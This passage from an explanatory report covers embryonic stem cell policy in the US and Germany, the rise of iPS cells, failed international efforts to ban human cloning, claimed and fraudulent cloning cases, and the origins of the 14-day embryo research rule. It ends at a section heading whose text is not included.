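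The anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Public Comment* (2026) urged NIH to go further and stop funding all research on embryonic stem cells, including work on the approved lines. NIH closed the consultation on 24 April. NIH (2026) had posted no outcome when it updated the consultation page in June, and it appears to have made no decision by early December. If NIH ended the funding, laboratories would have to turn to private donors and state programmes again. Californian scientists would be better placed than most, because voters there gave the state's stem cell agency another $5.5 billion in 2020.

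## Germany's stem cell law and the arrival of a substitute cell

Germany also uses a cut-off date for embryonic stem cell lines, but a scientist who ignores it can go to prison, even if a private donor paid for the work. The first of the two statutes that establish this rule, the Embryo Protection Act of December 1990, makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to use an embryo in the laboratory for any purpose other than preserving it. Parliament passed the act eight years before anyone grew human embryonic stem cells, but it covers deriving them because that destroys the embryo.

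The 1990 Act did not stop German laboratories from ordering stem cells made abroad, since a stem cell line is not an embryo. Parliament restricted such imports in 2002 with the Stem Cell Act. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), forbids the import and use of embryonic stem cells but allows both for research under licence. The cells must come from embryos that were left over from fertility treatment and donated without payment, and the foreign laboratory must have derived the line before the cut-off date. Applicants must also show that their project is important, that they have learned what they can from animal cells, and that they can probably answer the remaining question only with embryonic cells. Importing or using the cells without a licence carries up to three years in prison.

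### What the cut-off date was for

One stated purpose of the Stem Cell Act is to keep anyone in Germany from prompting the destruction of embryos elsewhere. Like Bush's 2001 cut-off, the Act's cut-off date was meant to keep demand, in this case from German researchers, from encouraging laboratories to derive new lines. The first cut-off date was 1 January 2002, which had already passed when parliament adopted the Act that April, so no laboratory could rush to derive lines before the deadline.

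The cutoff date only works if foreign laboratories expect it to stay fixed. Suppose one of them could earn €50,000 (an invented figure) from German customers with a new line. The line earns nothing in Germany if the date never moves, but if the laboratory sees a one-in-five chance that parliament will later move it far enough to include the line, the expected German income is €10,000. Parliament can choose a new date that has already passed, as it did in 2008, but moving the date once makes a second move more believable.

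### The argument in 2008

By 2007 German scientists were complaining that they could use only a few old stem cell lines, many of them contaminated with mouse cells, while colleagues abroad had hundreds. In late 2006 the German Research Foundation, the main public funder of university research, had called for an end to the cut-off date. Members of parliament then put forward several cross-party proposals. One group wanted to abolish the date, another wanted to keep it unchanged, and a third, led by Hubert Hüppe, wanted to ban imports entirely. The Hüppe group's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Sicherstellung des Embryonenschutzes* (2008), begins by stating that German law already forbids killing embryos to make the cells.

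René Röspel's group proposed a compromise bill, which reached the Bundestag in 2008 and would move the cutoff date once, to 1 May 2007. Its supporters argued that this would give scientists better cell lines without encouraging anyone to make new ones, because the new date was also in the past. Wolfgang Huber, who led Germany's Protestant church, accepted a single move, while the Catholic bishops opposed any change.

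Opponents thought that moving the date would undermine the law. Regine Kollek, a biologist who gave evidence to parliament in 2008, said the principle behind the Act was to add no new wrong to one that could no longer be prevented, and warned that a change would leave little of that principle. Some reformers wanted the date to advance automatically. An objection submitted to a Bundestag hearing in 2007 was that this would adjust German law to whatever the foreign market supplied, when the Act was supposed to rule out any causal link between German research and the killing of embryos.

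People on both sides could call the existing law inconsistent. The Ethikrat's *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* explains that the law treated the embryo as human life deserving full protection but allowed research on cells obtained by destroying embryos. Parliament adopted Röspel's bill on 11 April 2008 by 346 votes to 228, and has not moved the cutoff date again.

### Germans working abroad

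The 2002 Act also put German scientists at risk of prosecution for involvement in research abroad. Under the German criminal code, a person who helps from Germany with an act abroad can be liable even if the act is legal there. A biologist in Bonn who advised a London laboratory on a line from 2004 might therefore have been an accessory to a crime. The 2008 amendment removed this risk by limiting the offence to importing cells and using cells located in Germany. German scientists may now work with newer lines in London, or advise the laboratory from Germany, but they can't import the cells.

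Parliament made no such change to the Embryo Protection Act. Someone in Germany who asks a foreign laboratory to derive a line, or helps it to do so, still runs a considerable risk of prosecution, according to the Zentrale Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung's *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026). The commission, which reviews every licence application, thinks the cut-off date is unnecessary because the Act already deters Germans from prompting the destruction of embryos. But the Act covers only people who ask for a derivation or take part in it. The cut-off date also covers lines that a foreign laboratory derives without being asked, in the expectation of German demand.

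### Licences since 2002

German scientists were slow to apply. Stafford's *Stem cells trickle into Germany* reports that the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency that issues the licences, approved only five applications in roughly the first year. Some took this as a sign that leading scientists were moving their work abroad. By the end of 2025 the institute had issued 212 licences, and 102 groups at 57 institutions held valid ones. The commission had endorsed all 202 applications on which it had given an opinion.

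The licensing system never refuses anyone, but it still restricts research, because scientists know the cutoff date and don't apply to use newer lines. Breaking the rule would also be hard to hide. The institute keeps a public register of approved projects and their cell lines, and biologists normally name the line they used when they publish. A scientist who avoided detection by not publishing would gain very little from the work, whereas an Indian farmer can sell illegal cotton without telling anyone what it is.

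The commission's report lists what the cutoff date prevents. In 2025 a German-Israeli project could not use modified versions of CSES15, a line published in 2010. Scientists who move to Germany can't continue projects they started on newer lines. The date also rules out cells that laboratories have kept from the outset in an especially early, "naive" state. These cells are useful for modelling embryos but have existed only since about 2009. Companies and hospitals also prefer newer lines for treating patients, because laboratories derived some of them under the hygiene and record-keeping standards that medicines require.

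Yet the commission also says that old lines are enough for most projects in Germany and elsewhere. Most of the recently licensed German projects use H1 or H9, which date from 1998. The cut-off therefore hinders most laboratories only a little and a minority a great deal, which helps explain why it has lasted. The cut-off probably doesn't explain all of the constrained countries' small share of publications, since German scientists could use the world's most popular lines.

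The date probably saved few embryos, if any. The commission says that it had no recognisable benefit, because foreign laboratories derived hundreds of lines anyway. That doesn't settle whether it saved embryos, since the date was meant only to stop Germany from adding to the total. The commission's other evidence is stronger. Scientists worldwide published 726 new lines in 2006–2010 but only 72 in 2021–2025. Deriving and testing a line is expensive, and Germany issues only about ten licences a year, mostly for work on old lines, so a foreign laboratory would have little reason to derive a line just for German customers, even without the date.

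### Turning adult cells into stem cells

In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that they had made cells much like embryonic stem cells from mouse skin cells. A skin cell contains the same genes as an embryonic cell, but it has shut down the ones that keep an embryonic cell unspecialised. Takahashi and Yamanaka picked 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic cells and used viruses to insert extra copies into skin cells. They had engineered the skin cells so that only those that switched on a certain embryonic gene would survive a drug.

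With all 24 genes, a few colonies survived. The two scientists left out one gene at a time to see which ones mattered, and found that four were enough. These four genes make proteins that switch other genes on and off. Over a few weeks, the proteins restart the cell's own embryonic genes, which eventually keep the cell in its new state without help from the inserted copies. Very few treated cells complete the change, but those that do become iPS cells, which can multiply indefinitely.

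In November 2007 Yamanaka's team did the same with human cells. So did James Thomson's team in Wisconsin, using two of Yamanaka's four genes and two others. One of Yamanaka's genes can cause cancer, and the viruses used to deliver the genes left them permanently in the cell's DNA, so laboratories later developed ways to deliver the genes temporarily.

The method spread quickly because it needs only a skin or blood sample and ordinary laboratory equipment, with no embryos or eggs. German scientists don't need a licence to use it, because the Stem Cell Act covers only cells that come from embryos.

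### Whether the restrictions helped to cause the discovery

Yamanaka's own account is the most direct evidence that concern for embryos led to iPS cells. In a 2007 *New York Times* interview, quoted by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, he remembered looking at an embryo, thinking of his daughters and deciding that "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research". But he could have had this moral objection in a country with no restrictions. Japan's slow approval process for human embryonic stem cells may also have given him a practical reason to look for an alternative.

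Researchers also had good reasons, unrelated to embryos, to look for such a method. Cells made from a patient's own skin should be less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Dolly's birth in 1996 had shown that an egg can reset the nucleus of an adult cell, and biologists wanted to know how. Yamanaka made his breakthrough in mice, where the limits on human embryo research did not apply. In June 2007, ten months after the mouse result, Bush ordered NIH to support alternatives to embryonic stem cells.

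The discovery also depended on embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka chose many of his 24 genes from research on mouse embryonic cells, and both teams had to compare their human cells with embryonic ones to show that the method worked. Thomson, who had derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines, co-wrote a newspaper article in December 2007 arguing that the breakthrough had come despite the American limits. He had an interest in ending those limits, but he is probably right that a complete ban on embryonic stem cell research would have delayed the substitute cell.

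The restrictions more plausibly affected how fast scientists adopted iPS cells. An American laboratory could use federal money to work on them without a second set of equipment, and a German laboratory could start without applying for approval.

### How far iPS cells have replaced embryonic ones

In Germany, researchers at first used iPS cells alongside embryonic cells. Of the 53 projects licensed there from 2009 to 2013, 39 used both, often to compare them. From 2021 to 2025 only 9 of 49 did, and in 2025 none. The commission concludes that embryonic cells are still studied in their own right, contrary to what some people expected when iPS cells appeared. The number of newly licensed projects has hardly fallen, but these figures leave out laboratories that use only iPS cells, so they can't show how much research has switched to them.

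Clinical trials give a better comparison. The Robert Koch Institute counted trials worldwide by planned starting date.

| Planned start | Trials using embryonic stem cells | Trials using iPS cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 11 | 1 |
| 2014–2017 | 12 | 3 |
| 2018–2021 | 22 | 41 |
| 2022–2025 | 24 | 89 |

For a decade after the discovery, almost all the trials used embryonic cells, partly because those had a nine-year head start. iPS cells now account for nearly four in five new trials. The Science Media Center's *Gewebe-Ersatz aus Stammzellen* (2025) lists uses such as replacing blood platelets, repairing knee cartilage and treating strokes. But the number of embryonic trials hasn't fallen, so the new iPS trials seem mostly to have added to them rather than replaced them.

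iPS cells did not end the pressure for repeal immediately. Germany moved its date five months after the first human iPS cells, and Obama revoked Bush's limit eleven months after that. Since then German scientists have kept asking for reform, with less success. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, research minister until 2024, wanted to overhaul the rules for research on embryos and stem cells, according to *Ministerin will mehr Forschung an Embryonen und Stammzellen*. In April 2026 the Zentrale Ethik-Kommission, under a Catholic moral theologian as chair, called for an end to the cut-off. It also objected that the Act permits only research. A Munich group is testing insulin-producing cells made from H9 in animals, but German law would not let anyone use embryonic stem cells to manufacture the resulting treatment.

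A month later Germany's main science organisations asked the research minister to modernise the stem cell rules through a planned law on freedom to innovate. Their letter, *Innovationsfreiheitsgesetz* (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, 2026), calls German limits stricter than those in almost any other European country. But the request is one paragraph in a list of eleven, which also covers working hours and the tax on journal fees. In 2008, by contrast, parliament considered rival bills on the cut-off and held a free vote.

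### The 2026 dispute over adequacy

When NIH paused its review of new lines in January 2026, it asked scientists whether newer methods could replace embryonic stem cells, and Bhattacharya presented this as an open question. The Charlotte Lozier Institute answered that iPS cells are already a substitute because they can form the same tissues and, when matched to the patient, can avoid immune rejection. It added that the only stem cell treatments approved in the US use adult stem cells, and that patients may refuse treatments that come from embryos, as some refused COVID-19 vaccines because of their links to cell lines from aborted fetuses.

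The institute also says that trials with embryonic cells have been tapering off since 2019, but the German count shows slightly more planned for 2022–2025 than for the previous four years. In both counts, iPS cells have overtaken embryonic cells.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which represents almost 5,000 scientists, clinicians and ethicists, asked NIH to lift the pause. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the society called embryonic stem cells the "gold standard" and said that iPS cells can't fully match their ability to renew themselves and form every cell type. The society also pointed to late-stage American trials of embryonic cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Developers who switched to iPS cells at that stage would have to repeat much of the safety testing.

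FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, also wanted the pause lifted, but it asked for more spending on iPS cells too. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) says the money should go towards making the cells more uniform and building banks of lines from patients. This suggests that iPS cells still vary too much in quality to replace embryonic cells completely, but that some of the gap can be closed.

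German licences show why some laboratories still want embryonic cells. A Freiburg group is using them to study how an early embryo eliminates defective cells, and a reprogrammed skin cell is a less natural starting point for that work. The Hamburg company Evotec is studying Huntington's disease with embryonic lines into which American scientists had built different versions of the disease mutation. Evotec may want these lines less for their biology than for the work already put into them, which someone could in principle repeat in iPS cells. Both applicants had to persuade the commission that only embryonic cells would do, so they had a strong incentive to stress how those cells differ from iPS cells.

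The society also told NIH that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money can't pay for derivation. This argument leaves out the incentive to destroy embryos for new lines, which the American and German cut-off dates were meant to remove. But so few new lines are appearing anywhere that the number of embryos at stake is probably small.

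## The prohibition of human reproductive cloning

People who disagree about embryo research mostly agree in opposing reproductive cloning. Nearly every government, including those that fund embryo research, opposes using nuclear transfer to produce a baby. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done it, even in the many countries that don't forbid it, but for most of the ban's history nobody would have been able to.

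### The response to Dolly

In February 1997, news leaked that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult ewe's cell. Governments hurried to ban human cloning or to point out that they already had, according to *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) by Stanford law professor Henry Greely. Germany had already done so in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990. The European Parliament called on EU countries to ban all research into human cloning and impose criminal penalties, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Other International Bodies and Cloning*.

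The first binding international rule came from the Council of Europe, a human rights body larger than the EU. Its 1998 protocol forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Each country may decide what counts as a human being, and the Netherlands declared that the term covers only people after birth. A country could therefore join and still allow research on cloned embryos. But to join, it first had to accept the Council's broader convention on biomedicine, which Britain thought too strict about embryo research and Germany thought too lax. Only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol by 2017, according to Langlois's *The global governance of human cloning* (2017).

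Some national laws had gaps. Britain's 1990 law described embryos as products of fertilisation, so in November 2001 a court ruled that it did not cover cloned embryos, which are made without fertilisation. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning 19 days later. Langlois notes that most countries' laws refer specifically to nuclear transfer and so do not cover newer techniques. Canada avoided this problem by forbidding cloning by any technique.

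Counts of the countries with a ban vary, and none is recent. UNESCO counted fewer than 30 among 191 states in the early 2000s, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* puts the number at about 46, and in 2007 the United Nations University put it at more than 50. People have cited a figure of about 70 since 2018, usually without listing the countries. The safest statement is that at least 50 countries have a ban and more than half of the world's countries probably do not.

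The totals also depend on what counts as a ban. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of 30 countries, lists China as having no statute, only ministry regulations that prohibit reproductive cloning and allow research cloning. Austria's 1992 law prohibits both kinds only by implication.

### How research cloning blocked a treaty

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning. Sixty-three national science academies urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning everywhere but leave research cloning legal, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*.

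By 2003 governments had split between two proposed treaties. Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 countries, including the United States, Italy and Spain, sponsored a resolution for such a treaty. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others sponsored a rival resolution for a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning but let each country set its own rules on cloning for research.

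Both camps wanted everything in a narrow treaty, but some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. If scientists may make cloned embryos but may not start a pregnancy, the embryos can only be frozen or destroyed. American opponents call such laws "clone-and-kill", according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The governments that feared an endorsement ranked a total ban first, no treaty second and a narrow treaty last, while those that wanted research cloning ranked a narrow treaty first, no treaty second and a total ban last. Each side would therefore accept having no treaty to block the one the other side wanted.

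A majority could still have adopted one of the texts. On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. If one country had switched its vote, the committee would have gone on to consider the two proposals. A total ban might have passed, but a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and Britain, China and Japan would not have ratified this one.

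The General Assembly shortened the delay to a year, and in November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and the rest absent, so fewer than half of the members voted for it. The declaration calls on governments to ban human cloning only to the extent that it is "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that sees no conflict between research cloning and human dignity can read this as permitting research cloning, and South Africa, which abstained, said it read it that way.

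The speeches after the vote, which the United Nations (2005) summarised, show how little governments disagreed about reproductive cloning. China, India, Belgium and Spain voted against the declaration but condemned reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said there was still unanimity that states should ban it. France, Canada and Norway voted no even though all three prohibited research cloning at home. Norway's delegate said his government would have accepted a declaration only if it was adopted by consensus. Britain blamed the failure on countries that would not let others permit research cloning, and Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any mention of human life.

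UNESCO tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a treaty. The group withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and renewed it in 2010. Germany and Brazil then called a treaty premature, and a member of UNESCO's expert committee asked why they had thought one timely in 2001. The committee dropped the matter in 2011. Its departing chair thought agreement impossible because the underlying dispute was about the status of the embryo. By 2015 member states were more receptive to a ban on reproductive cloning, but Langlois found that nothing practical had followed.

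The dispute concerned research cloning, but when the Assembly voted in 2005, nobody had actually obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The following year, researchers made the first iPS cells, which offer many of the same benefits. Supporters of a total ban also feared that research cloning would supply the embryos and skills needed for reproductive cloning. Laboratories have made cloned human embryos since 2013, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has transferred one to a uterus.

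### Why the United States has no federal law

Congress divided in the same way. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban creating cloned embryos for any purpose. It passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 204 votes to 213. Either bill would have banned reproductive cloning.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claims authority over reproductive cloning under older laws. Its *Letter about Human Cloning* (October 1998), sent to the committees that review research on human subjects, says that anyone who wants to create a human being by cloning must first apply to the agency. The FDA said it would refuse permission until applicants had dealt with "major unresolved safety questions". Legal scholars have questioned whether laws about drugs and biological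 products extend to making a baby. The FDA's stated reason for refusing is safety, and it would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

After its 1998 letter, the FDA stopped Clonaid, a company trying to clone people, from working in West Virginia, according to Greely. In March 2001 the agency also repeated its claim of authority over human cloning in letters to researchers. The New Atlantis therefore understates what the agency did when it says the 1998 letter led to no further action.

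State laws fill part of the gap. About a decade ago, The New Atlantis, which opposes all human cloning, counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten, including California, that banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no cloning law. A bill to ban all human cloning in New York was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A05987* (2025).

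Research cloning remains legal under federal law, but scientists can't use federal money for it, according to the FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*. Oregon, where scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, had no cloning law of its own. An Oregon scientist who transferred such an embryo to a uterus would therefore have been subject to FDA regulation, but not to any statute that mentions cloning.

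### Claims, a fraud and real cloned embryos

Richard Seed, a physicist from Chicago, announced plans for a cloning clinic soon after Dolly but seems never to have acted on them. Clonaid, founded in 1997 by the Raëlians, a religious group that believes aliens created human life, got further. It set up a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, with money from a local lawyer whose baby son had died, and moved to the Bahamas after the FDA stepped in. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests of the children, saying it wanted to protect the families' privacy, and few people believed its claims.

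Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, fertility specialists in Rome and Kentucky, said in 2001 that they would clone a baby within two years. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021) places Antinori's project in "an undisclosed country", and Antinori also talked of working on a ship in international waters. Each man later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. In 2009 Zavos said that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, without a lasting pregnancy.

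According to the same work, these projects, along with Dolly, spurred countries to legislate against human reproductive cloning. Three would-be cloners put their case to an American scientific panel in 2001. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), recommended a legal ban, to be reviewed within five years, because the procedure was dangerous and likely to fail.

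Scientists did believe the human cloning claims of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean researcher who was trying to obtain stem cells, not babies. In 2004 he reported a stem cell line from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 he reported 11 more from only 185 eggs. His university found that he had fabricated the results. He had used more than 2,000 eggs, some from women on his own staff, and had produced no cloned stem cell lines.

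Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon obtained the first confirmed stem cell lines from cloned human embryos in 2013, after practising on more than 15,000 monkey eggs. The main obstacle was that human eggs tend to start dividing while a technician is still removing the nucleus. Adding caffeine to the dish delayed this. Other laboratories soon repeated the result, and in 2014 scientists obtained lines from adults' cells. So probably nobody had a cloned human embryo worth transferring to a womb before 2013.

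### How often cloning works

In an adult cell, chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins it winds around keep most genes switched off. The egg has to erase these marks within hours and usually fails to erase them all. Many embryos stop growing. Others implant but form a faulty placenta, so the foetus dies or, particularly in cattle and sheep, grows abnormally large and endangers the mother.

Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, which matches the "276 failed attempts" in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2001). Most of those eggs never became usable embryos. The scientists transferred only 29 embryos, so the success rate per transferred embryo was about 3%. Later work on monkeys has not achieved a higher rate per transfer, except in one result based on a handful of embryos.

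| Animal and year reported | Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1997 | Adult | 29 | 1 |
| Dog, 2005 | Adult | 1,095 | 2, one of which died at three weeks |
| Long-tailed macaque, 2018 | Foetus | 79 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, 2018 | Adult | 181 | 2, both of which soon died |
| Long-tailed macaque, 2019 | Young adult | 325 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024 | Foetus | 11 | 1 |

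A group in Shanghai produced the 2018 macaques by adding two substances that help the egg erase the old marks. Six pregnancies from foetal cells led to the two surviving babies. For the rhesus monkey, scientists replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with the same part from an ordinary embryo. The 2019 macaques came from a young adult's skin, although Futurism's *Meat Space*, an article about a biotechnology company, says that scientists have cloned primates only from foetal cells.

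Cloning livestock and pets is now a small industry. Published success rates are usually 5–20% of transferred embryos in cattle and 1–5% in most other farm animals. Korean laboratories raised the rate for dogs to a few per cent within several years of the first cloned dog. Companies that clone pets and horses say their methods keep improving, but they have a commercial interest in saying so. In human fertility treatment, about a third of embryos transferred to women under 35 lead to a birth.

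The 2019 macaque figures give a rough idea of what cloning an adult human would take. For each birth, the group transferred 65 embryos and used 13 surrogate mothers. If one human egg in five yielded an embryo fit to transfer and each donor provided 15 eggs (both figures are assumptions), one birth would take 325 eggs from 22 donors. American donors typically received about $5,000, according to The New Atlantis, so the eggs would cost $110,000. If the surrogates received an average of $50,000 each, they would add $650,000. A rich person could afford that, even after paying for a laboratory and staff. Finding 35 women and a competent team willing to take part would be harder, particularly if the client wanted to keep the project secret.

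### Why there is no cloned child

In 2007 Brendan Tobin, a barrister who co-wrote the United Nations University's report, told Inter Press Service that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and that tens of millions of infertile couples might welcome them. In 2020 Greely said he did not know why nobody was even announcing plans to clone humans any more.

Announcements are a poor measure of attempts, though. Seed never made an attempt, and neither Clonaid nor Antinori and Zavos offered evidence that they had made a usable embryo. The number of serious attempts may have been close to zero all along. The decline after 2004 was in the number of people who could get press coverage by promising a clone, and after Eve and Hwang, journalists had good reason to be sceptical.

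The law does not appear to be the main obstacle to human cloning, since cloners could move to a country without a ban. Clonaid left the United States after the FDA intervened, and Antinori and Zavos kept their location secret. Greely points out that many countries still have no ban and that the laws have changed little in two decades, so they don't explain why people stopped announcing plans. Doctors also cross borders when patients want something badly enough. In 2016 a New York clinic reported the birth of a boy after it had moved the nucleus of his mother's egg into a donor's egg, to spare him a mitochondrial disease. The FDA did not permit this, so the clinic transferred the embryo in Mexico. The technique is similar to cloning, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has gone abroad to do the same with a cloned embryo.

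Fear of professional disgrace should most restrain the people with the most skill, since they have the most to lose, and leave attempts to outsiders. The record fits this well: the public claims came from a physicist, a religious group and two fertility specialists whom other scientists criticised, while Mitalipov and the others who could make cloned embryos did not transfer them to a womb. But disgrace doesn't deter everyone, as the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018 showed. If it were the only restraint, someone with the skill would probably have tried to clone a baby too, so something else must make cloning less tempting than gene editing.

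The danger to mother and child is a good reason not to clone, and people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly accept it, as Langlois notes. If it were the main reason the prohibition has lasted, interest in cloning people should have grown as the technique improved, but no announcements of human cloning followed the cloned human embryos of 2013 or the cloned macaques of 2018. Low success rates did not stop the pioneers of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) either. In the work that produced the first IVF birth in 1978, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe carried out about 112 embryo transfers in England, which led to two live births. That is roughly the success rate for cloned macaques. But most of their failures were embryos that did not implant, whereas clones often die late in pregnancy or soon after birth, and fewer doctors would risk that. The danger could therefore still be the main reason,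 and this can be tested if cloning becomes much safer.

Human cloning seems to have few customers even where it is legal, and improvements in the technique seem to cause little excitement, as we would expect if demand were weak. The lawyer in West Virginia shows that some bereaved parents want a clone, and Greely adds that there are now more billionaires who hope to live forever. But a clone would be a baby and would grow into a different person from the dead child or billionaire whose genes it shared. Even pet cloning has remained a small business, though its customers don't face the legal or medical risks of human cloning.

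Most infertile couples want a child related to both of them, which cloning can't provide. Since the early 1990s, doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many men with very few sperm become fathers. Donated eggs and sperm help many other infertile people. If these easier routes explain the absence of clones, the remaining demand should come from people who produce no eggs or sperm and refuse a donor. Scientists are now trying to help them without cloning. In September 2025 Mitalipov's group, one of the few able to clone human embryos, reported putting the nucleus of a skin cell into an emptied egg, getting the egg to discard about half of the chromosomes, and then fertilising it. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes, but the aim was a child with two genetic parents, which more people want than a clone.

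The easier routes existed before Dolly, so they can't explain any decline in interest since then. iPS cells may have contributed indirectly, because fewer scientists had a reason to learn nuclear transfer in human eggs once these cells were available.

Weak demand and danger probably explain most of why there are no known human clones. The ban has faced little pressure because few people want a clone badly enough to recruit dozens of women for a procedure that usually fails. The prospect of professional disgrace deters most people with the necessary skill. The law seems to have less effect on how many people are cloned worldwide than on where anyone could attempt it, since it keeps cloning out of the well-equipped clinics of Europe and North America. Someone could still have succeeded in secret, because a cloned child would look like any other, and only a genetic comparison with the donor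 would show that the child was a clone.

### Proposals to clone bodies for organs

Demand could change if people wanted clones for spare parts instead of as children. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, had pitched "brainless human clones" to investors, according to Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026). The company's public plan was to grow monkey organs in "sacks" without brains, as an alternative to animal testing. But its founder, John Schloendorn, had signed a letter in 2023 that discussed "body replacement cloning", and he spoke on "Full Body Replacement" at a longevity event in Boston in September 2025, according to Silicon Canals.

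R3 Bio categorically denied intending to make human clones. In a later statement, the company said it does not work with live primates, but Improbable Research noted that it did not address whether the reporting was accurate. There is no evidence that the company has cloned a human or any animal larger than a rodent, according to The Public's *A US start-up has announced research into 'body-like structures' for growing organs*.

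Existing rules would treat such a project differently depending on where it took place. In Canada, making the cloned embryo would already be a crime. California's ban covers cloning meant to start a pregnancy that could result in the birth of a human being. A company might argue that a body without a working brain is not a human being, or that an artificial womb involves no pregnancy. The FDA says that nuclear transfer is legal in the United States, but it requires researchers to get its permission before using the resulting cells in patients, so it could still intervene at the transplant stage.

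A body grown from an embryo would also need years to produce adult-sized organs, and the donor of the nucleus might not have that long. Some people who want replacement tissue are trying the legal substitute, iPS cells. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who campaigns for longer life, announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had a dish of his own iPS cells. Johnson hopes to grow organs from them, but scientists don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

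## The 14-day embryo rule and the bar on gene-edited babies

Cloning a person is still so hard that almost nobody has been able to break the ban on it, but two related limits have faced a real test. One bars scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and the other bars them from starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose genes they have edited. Governments first adopted both limits before anyone could break them, which became possible in the 2010s. Scientists seem to have obeyed the 14-day rule since then, but a researcher in China broke the editing rule within a few years, and several companies now hope to edit embryos.

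### A limit nobody could reach

In 1978, the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, raised the question of what scientists might do with embryos outside the body. The next year, an ethics board advising the US health department cautiously backed embryo research, as long as scientists kept no embryo alive beyond 14 days. That seemed ample because laboratories were still struggling to keep embryos alive at all, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. It is a crime there to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of a structure called the primitive streak if that comes sooner.

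The primitive streak is a line of cells from which the embryo's body starts to form. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that an embryo can split into twins or merge with another embryo until the streak appears, so the streak roughly marks when the embryo becomes a single individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could check. She said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

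*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that almost every country whose rules expressly permit embryo research has adopted a version of the limit. Britain and Canada impose it through criminal law, but in many other places it is only professional guidance. The United States has no federal statute imposing it. Germany does not allow embryo research at all.

According to Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), for most of the rule's history nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. An embryo normally implants in the womb at about that age, and embryos in a dish had nothing to implant in.

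### The experiments of 2016

In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, found conditions in which embryos would attach to the dish and keep developing. The embryos reached 12 or 13 days, according to Greely. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out that the law required the British team to stop, while the American team was only following an international norm.

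Scientists have reported keeping monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, according to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, so human embryos could probably survive past 14 days too. Nobody can prove this without breaking the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy research centre, says laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than technical limits.

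According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, researchers have reported stopping within the 14-day limit in every published experiment. Violations could be missing from this record, because a scientist who went further would struggle to publish the result and, in Britain, would be confessing to a crime. But, as with Germany's cut-off date, an academic would gain little from results kept secret, and a British laboratory would risk its licence for a few extra days of data.

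### Asking for a longer limit

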